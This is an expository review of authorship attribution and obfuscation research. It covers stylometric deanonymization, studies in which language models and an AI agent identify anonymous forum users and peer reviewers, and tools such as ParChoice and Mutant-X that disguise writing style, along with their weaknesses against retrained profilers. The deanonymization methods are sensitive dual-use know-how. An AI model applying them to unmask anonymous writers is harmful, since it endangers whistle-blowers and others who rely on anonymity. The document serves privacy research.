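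Narayanan and colleagues (2012) used a much larger pool of 100,000 blogs. Their features included word length, punctuation, function words and pairs of grammatical categories, which depend less on topic than ordinary vocabulary does. They named the right author just over 20% of the time. A random guess would be right once in 100,000 attempts, so this is strong evidence that style carries information about identity.

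Gröndahl and Asokan call even this a genuine privacy threat. Security designers have to hold defences to a higher standard than attacks, and a method that greatly improves an attacker's odds is enough to count as a threat. The attacker may also have far fewer than 100,000 suspects. In one scenario from the literature, Alice complains anonymously about her job on a blog, and her abusive employer, Bob, tries to identify her. Bob needs to consider only his own staff, and results on pools of 20 or fewer candidates suggest that he would often succeed. He could also do a great deal of harm by identifying the wrong person. The survey found that no automatic method of disguising writing style available at the time reliably preserved a text's meaning.

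### Anonymous writers and language models

Language models have made the threat much greater, partly because they can use what people say as well as how they say it. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) matched LinkedIn profiles to accounts on the technology forum Hacker News, after removing names and links from the accounts. Language models summarized what each account revealed about its owner, searched some 89,000 candidates for similar profiles, and weighed the evidence for the closest ones. At a setting where 99% of its answers were right, the system found 45.1% of the matches. An older method based on lists of attributes found 0.1%.

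The pool was nearly as large as Narayanan's, but the two results measure different things, because Lermen and colleagues describe content as their primary signal. A person who mentions an employer, a city and an unusual hobby can be easy to find, whatever their punctuation. A skilled investigator could use the same clues, and the main change is the cost. In a related test, an AI agent that searched the web identified 226 of 338 Hacker News users for between $1 and $4 per profile. All these users had linked their accounts to their real names before the researchers removed the links, so they were probably less careful than people who need to hide.

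Style measures alone do not solve the problem of finding candidate authors. In *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) asked an agent built on GPT-4.1 to list 20 possible authors for each of 1,000 news articles. The list included the true author for 1.2% of the articles. When the agent could search a database of authors and their earlier articles by keyword and similarity of content, the figure rose to 78.1%. Style measures did help with the narrower task of deciding whether a particular journalist had written an article, raising the F1 score from 0.50 to as much as 0.65.

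Newer models can sometimes identify an author without a database. Researchers gave five models 15,136 unpublished peer reviews from ICML 2020, a machine learning conference, and asked who had written each one. The models had no web access, no list of candidates and no samples to compare. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right person for 55.4% of the reviews, according to 一水's *审稿人匿名的时代结束了！Claude一句话就能找出谁是谁* (2026), a Chinese news article about the study. Gemini 4 Argon was right for 37.7% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for 5.4%. On 398 private reviews from other conferences, Fable 5.2 was right 56% of the time.

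A model might identify who wrote a text by recognizing the style, or by knowing who works on the subject. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) describes a check on 34 recent papers about language technology. Claude Opus 5.5 was given partial information about each paper and had to name one senior and one junior researcher who work on its topic. It named at least one of the paper's authors 12% of the time from five keywords, and 53% of the time from the title and abstract. Accuracy was higher still when the model read the full text and had to say who wrote it. The researchers found the same advantage for full texts with published peer reviews.

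So topic alone doesn't explain the results, but style doesn't necessarily explain the rest. A full paper also contains methods, references and opinions, all of which can point to an author, and the abstract itself contains some of the author's style. A better test would be to paraphrase each text, keeping its content, and measure how far accuracy falls.

Other research on peer review also suggests that content matters a lot in identifying authors. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) reports that language models picked the right author of a short scientific text 42% of the time, while human researchers did so 11% of the time. The paper attributes this difference partly to how well the models capture fine-grained relationships between concepts.

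Many people now ask a language model to polish their writing, which may weaken stylistic clues. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, found that such polishing reduced the variation in writing complexity by 21% to 50%, while the core content survived. A whistle-blower who polishes a complaint might therefore be harder to identify from sentence length or punctuation, but polishing will not help much if the complaint describes a meeting that only three people attended.

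## ParChoice, a tool that disguises an author's style by paraphrase

ParChoice, the paraphrasing tool that Gröndahl and Asokan released in 2020, kept a text's meaning far more often than earlier neural tools, though it still got many sentences wrong. It could fool a profiler, but retraining the profiler on disguised text undid most of the effect.

### Earlier ways to hide a writing style

People can disguise their writing style manually. Michael Brennan and Rachel Greenstadt asked 12 people to describe their neighbourhood in a style unlike their own, and then to describe their day in the style of the novelist Cormac McCarthy. These texts and samples of their ordinary writing make up the Brennan-Greenstadt corpus, which a later study extended with writing from online workers.

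The first classifiers tried on the disguised texts did no better than chance, according to *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* (Wang, 2023). This was partly because the classifiers were weak. A later team scaled the features of the extended corpus properly and picked the right author from five candidates about 35% of the time (chance is 20%) and from 40 candidates about 15% of the time (chance is 2.5%).

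Disguising one's style by hand is also slow, and the writer has to do it in every anonymous post. Online workers can do the rewriting instead, but Gröndahl and Asokan point out in their survey that the adversary might be one of the workers.

Automatic methods either failed to hide the author or changed the meaning. Round-trip translation, in which software translates a text into another language and back, often left the author identifiable. After one team sent texts through German and Japanese, classifiers still recognized the authors 92% of the time on average. A4NT, a neural network trained to fool a profiler, succeeded against the one it trained with, but when converting between the styles of Barack Obama and Donald Trump, it turned "because i do care" into "because they don't care".

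### How ParChoice rewrites a sentence

ParChoice generates many paraphrases of a sentence and then picks one. Suppose a whistle-blower has written "The company didn't lift the restriction." The table shows the number of versions after each step, including the original, assuming each dictionary offers one substitute.

| Step | Choices | Versions so far |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | The original; "The restriction wasn't lifted by the company"; "I don't think (that) the company lifted the restriction"; "I don't think (that) the restriction was lifted by the company" | 6 |
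| Paraphrase database | "restriction" or "constraint" | 12 |
| WordNet | "lift" or "revoke" | 24 |
| Simple rules and typos | "n't", "not" or "nt" | 72 |

The grammar step uses a parser and a neural network to switch sentences between active and passive voice and to rephrase negative sentences and yes-or-no questions. Two of the four sentences can include or omit "that", which makes six versions in total.

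The Paraphrase Database, PPDB, is a large collection of phrases with similar meanings. ParChoice uses 245,691 pairs that PPDB marks as equivalent. Each entry records the grammatical setting in which the swap works, and ParChoice filters out swaps that don't fit. "I am sorry" can become "I regret" before a clause, as in "I am sorry you left", but not in "I am sorry about the noise".

WordNet is a dictionary that groups words by sense. It lists only base forms such as "revoke", so ParChoice adds the right ending when it replaces "lifted" with "revoked". ParChoice also has to guess which sense of a word the author meant.

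The simple rules expand or form contractions such as "didn't", remove commas, and swap near-equivalents such as "someone" and "somebody". The typo step drops apostrophes and copies misspellings from samples of the target style. A spell checker can undo these typos, as it can in attacks on hate speech detectors, but it would also erase spelling habits that help a profiler.

The number of versions multiplies at every step, so ParChoice limits the dictionary replacements to 1,000 per sentence. It also limits how much a version can differ from the original, which could rule out some of the 72 versions.

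Some of ParChoice's rules change the meaning even when they work as designed. "I don't think the company lifted the restriction" expresses an opinion, while the original states a fact, and that difference matters in a complaint about an employer. ParChoice also treats "can" and "might" as interchangeable. In one published example, it turned "i can tell you" into "you might well be told by me".

To choose among the versions, ParChoice runs each one through the surrogate profiler, the author's stand-in for the adversary's profiler, and scores it:

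score = P(target style) − P(author's own style)

ParChoice picks the version with the highest score. With only two possible styles, that is the version that looks least like the author's own writing. With more than two, the author can aim for a particular person's style.

In the best case, which Gröndahl and Asokan call query access, the surrogate is the adversary's own profiler. They also tested a surrogate whose design and training data differed from the profiler's.

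### How much of the meaning survived

Gröndahl and Asokan compared ParChoice with A4NT and two other neural tools. All three neural tools try to convert a sentence into numbers that represent its content without its style, then generate a new sentence from those numbers. The researchers used restaurant reviews labelled by the writer's gender, blog posts labelled by age group, posts by two bloggers they called Alice and Bob, and speeches by Trump and Obama. They checked 100 output sentences from each collection and counted the acceptable paraphrases.

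| Tool | Reviews | Blogs by age | Alice and Bob | Trump and Obama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParChoice | 54% | 59% | 60% | 61% |
| A4NT | 31% | 44% | 16% | 6% |
| Back-translation network | 3% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Cross-aligned autoencoder | 2% | 15% | 1% | 0% |

A4NT often returned the sentence unchanged, which counted as acceptable. Without those sentences, its 44% on blogs falls to 2%.

The researchers were judging their own tool here, so their user study is a useful check. Twenty people each compared 20 restaurant review sentences with the four tools' versions and rated how similar the meanings were from 0 to 5. They saw only sentences that the tools had changed. ParChoice averaged 2.7, A4NT averaged 1.7, and the other two averaged less than 1. Only 41% of ParChoice's sentences scored 4 or 5. Only a quarter of the participants were native English speakers, so some may have missed finer differences.

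ParChoice was clearly better than its rivals, but its output wasn't safe to post without checking. At a success rate of 60%, a ten-sentence complaint would contain about four faulty sentences. Many of the errors came from choosing the wrong sense of a word, as when ParChoice replaced "man" with "mankind". An author can correct the errors, but this weakens the disguise somewhat. In a test on 100 corrected review sentences, ParChoice still lowered the accuracy of two word-based profilers by 31 and 26 percentage points, while none of its rivals lowered it by more than 14.

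### How well the disguise worked

The next table gives the accuracy of a word-based LSTM profiler and how far ParChoice lowered it. In the last column, ParChoice picked paraphrases at random, without a surrogate.

| Text | Accuracy before disguise | Drop with query access | Drop with a separate surrogate | Drop with random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews by gender | 83% | 44 points | 36 points | 12 points |
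| Blogs by age | 62% | 37 points | 22 points | 4 points |
| Alice and Bob | 91% | 47 points | 21 points | 10 points |
| Trump and Obama | 82% | 47 points | 23 points | 9 points |

With a separate surrogate, the profiler still distinguished Alice from Bob about 70% of the time. That surrogate counted words, and it helped less against a profiler that used Writeprints features such as punctuation and letter frequencies, where the drops were only 9 to 20 points. An author who doesn't know which features the adversary uses may therefore get much less protection than the LSTM results suggest.

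ParChoice can also imitate a chosen person. Five bloggers give 20 pairs of author and target, and Gröndahl and Asokan report success in 15 of them. Their detailed results show that they counted a pair as a success if the profiler assigned more of the author's sentences to the target than to the real author, although they describe success as assigning most of the sentences to the target. The profiler assigned more than half of the sentences to the target in only three pairs.

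The 15 successes also depended on query access. The same output succeeded for only one pair against a profiler of a different design. Imitation also raises an ethical problem, because a successful imitation directs suspicion at someone else.

For whole documents, the researchers used the two Brennan-Greenstadt corpora and compared ParChoice with two tools that replace words and apply rules. PAN2016 moves features such as sentence length towards the average for a collection. Mutant-X replaces words with others that occur in similar contexts, tests the results on the profiler, keeps the best versions and repeats the process. ParChoice used the same search but paraphrased one random sentence at a time. In a combined version, Mutant-X was applied to any document that ParChoice had failed to disguise.

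| Tool | Documents that fooled the profiler | Sentences changed | Acceptable among changed sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAN2016 | 13% | 98% | 44% |
| Mutant-X | 60% | 72% | 32% |
| ParChoice | 47% | 25% | 60% |
| ParChoice, then Mutant-X | 77% | 41% | 53% |

The first two columns are for a test with five authors. With 45 authors, the combination fooled the profiler every time. The last column is for 81 sentences, drawn from all the document tests, that every tool had changed. If unchanged sentences are counted as keeping their meaning, about 90% of the sentences in a ParChoice document would keep theirs, compared with 81% for the combination and 51% for Mutant-X. In 19 of its errors, Mutant-X reversed the meaning of words, such as by replacing "more" with "less". ParChoice did this once.

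### What a prepared adversary can do

All the ParChoice and Mutant-X results on documents depended on query access to the profiler, a random forest (a group of decision trees whose training is partly random). When Gröndahl and Asokan retrained it on the same data, with no disguised examples, ParChoice's success rate with five authors fell from 47% to 20%, and Mutant-X's fell from 60% to 17%. The rate for PAN2016, which does not query the profiler, rose from 13% to 20%, matching ParChoice. Much of the original success must have come from wording that happened to fool one trained model.

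*Avengers Ensemble! Improving Transferability of Authorship Obfuscation* (2021) describes an attempt to solve this problem by having Mutant-X use a group of classifiers. The success rate was 71.9% when the adversary used the same group, but still only 15.8% when the adversary used logistic regression.

Adversarial training on ParChoice's output is a more serious threat. When ParChoice made Alice's sentences resemble Bob's, the original profiler recognized only 36% of them as hers. After adversarial training, it recognized 88%, the same share it had recognized of her undisguised sentences before retraining. Its accuracy on her undisguised sentences rose slightly, to 90%. With five authors, adversarial training recovered much but not all of the lost accuracy.

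Random selection had a different result. The next table averages the two directions, Alice disguised as Bob and Bob as Alice.

| Disguise | Original profiler's accuracy | Accuracy after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Selection with query access | 44% | 90% |
| Random selection | 82% | 43% |

Gröndahl and Asokan conclude that random selection can partly protect an author against adversarial training. However, an adversary who finds that retraining makes the profiler less accurate can return to the original profiler, which is right 82% of the time. Against an adversary who uses the better profiler in each case, random selection lowers accuracy from 91% to 82% and guided selection lowers it only to 90%, so neither protects the author much.

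The researchers suggest that random paraphrases vary enough to dilute the author's usual habits in the training data. That could explain a fall to 50%, the level expected from guessing, but not a fall to 43%. The result comes from one pair of bloggers and one type of profiler, so it needs repeating.

In *A Girl Has A Name, And It's ... Adversarial Authorship Attribution for Deobfuscation*, Zhai, Rusert and colleagues (2022) found the same weakness in other tools. Their classifier identified 15 bloggers with 76.7% accuracy. A tool called Mutant-X reduced this to 44.3%, and training the classifier on Mutant-X's output brought it back to 75.7%. When the classifier trained on a mixture of output from Mutant-X and a second tool, it still reached 69.0% on Mutant-X texts. The adversary therefore doesn't need to know which tool the author used, as long as the training data includes that tool's output.

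ParChoice's results have much less independent support than Mutant-X's. Zhai's team did not run ParChoice, and Wang's review lists it without a figure for its effectiveness. *A Multifaceted Framework to Evaluate Evasion, Content Preservation, and Misattribution* (Altakrori, Scialom and colleagues, 2022) cites ParChoice's error analysis but tests Mutant-X and other methods.

Altakrori and colleagues also retested round-trip translation, using a modern neural translator. On texts by ten authors from the extended Brennan-Greenstadt corpus, it lowered identification accuracy from 77.6% to 64.2%, while Mutant-X lowered it only to 73.6%. Translation also did best on a test of whether questions about a text's content still have the same answers after rewriting. Most of the failures in the 2019 survey involved older translation software, so its findings on this method are partly out of date. But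 on news articles, translation lowered accuracy by only about two points.

### Detecting the disguise itself

An adversary who can tell that a text has been disguised knows when to use a retrained profiler. In 2012, Afroz, Brennan and Greenstadt trained a classifier to separate ordinary, disguised and imitative texts in the extended Brennan-Greenstadt corpus (*Detecting Hoaxes, Frauds, and Deception in Writing Style Online*). Its F1 score was 96.6% overall, 89.5% for disguised texts and 85% for imitations.

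The subject matter may have helped, since every disguised text described a neighbourhood and every imitation described the writer's day in the third person. Words such as "she", "he" and "herself" were among the best signs of imitation, but this could reflect the instruction to use the third person as much as the attempt to imitate. Removing the features most closely tied to content made little difference, but pronouns would have remained.

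The classifier did much worse on other kinds of disguise. It flagged only 57.1% of winning entries from contests to imitate Ernest Hemingway and William Faulkner. It flagged just 14% of the posts on "A Gay Girl in Damascus", a blog by an American man posing as a Syrian woman, and Afroz and colleagues say that result could be chance. Ordinary authorship analysis did better on the blog, attributing 54% of the posts to the real author.

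Software can leave more consistent traces. The 2019 survey describes a classifier that could tell Google's round-trip translations from Bing's about 91% of the time. Another team identified the intermediate language with at least 90% accuracy. Gröndahl and Asokan still doubt that a general detector is possible, because these classifiers needed examples from the tools they were meant to recognize.

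*A Girl Has A Name* (2020) provides some evidence against that view. Its detectors recognized the output of Mutant-X and two other tools with an average F1 of 0.87, because the disguised text read less smoothly than ordinary writing. Clumsy wording could help detect many different tools, but it would be little help with a tool that writes fluently, as language models now do.

### Disguise with language models

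A language model can rewrite a whole passage at once, so it avoids many of the errors that ParChoice made by replacing words one at a time. It also needs no surrogate profiler. In *I Am No One* (2026), a program first builds a profile of the author's habits from writing samples. A language model then rewrites the text to suppress those habits while keeping the content.

In *Personalized Author Obfuscation with Large Language Models* (2025), simply asking a language model to hide the author made it noticeably harder to verify who wrote a text. The results fell into two groups, with large effects for some authors and small ones for others. Telling the model which habits gave each author away reduced the gap.

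More elaborate methods do not always work better. *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting* (2026) tested rewriting against attackers who had other posts by every student in the pool. Rewriting lowered the risk of identification, most of all against the strongest attacker, but on two of the three collections nearly all the methods left similar levels of risk.

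*ECHO* (2026), a study of an attack that links anonymous peer reviews to conference submissions, gives the clearest figures on how well paraphrasing preserves meaning. An AI system paraphrased the reviews into neutral academic English, and the paraphrases scored above 0.99 for similarity of content. This is much better than ParChoice's garbled sentences, although a score for a whole review might not reveal a single missing "not".

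The paraphrasing removed more than half of the information the attacker got from style, but almost none of what it got from content. The attacker's top ten matches included the correct one for 63.4% of the original reviews and 49.7% of the paraphrased ones, compared with 5.3% by chance.

The attacker in that test did not adapt to the rewriting. An adversary who knew which model the authors used could run the candidates' other writing through it before comparing the texts, much as in adversarial training against ParChoice. *Unraveling Interwoven Roles of Large Language Models in Authorship Privacy* (2025) found that disguise usually beat imitation when language models did both, but that repeated attempts to imitate the original author gradually restored parts of the hidden style.
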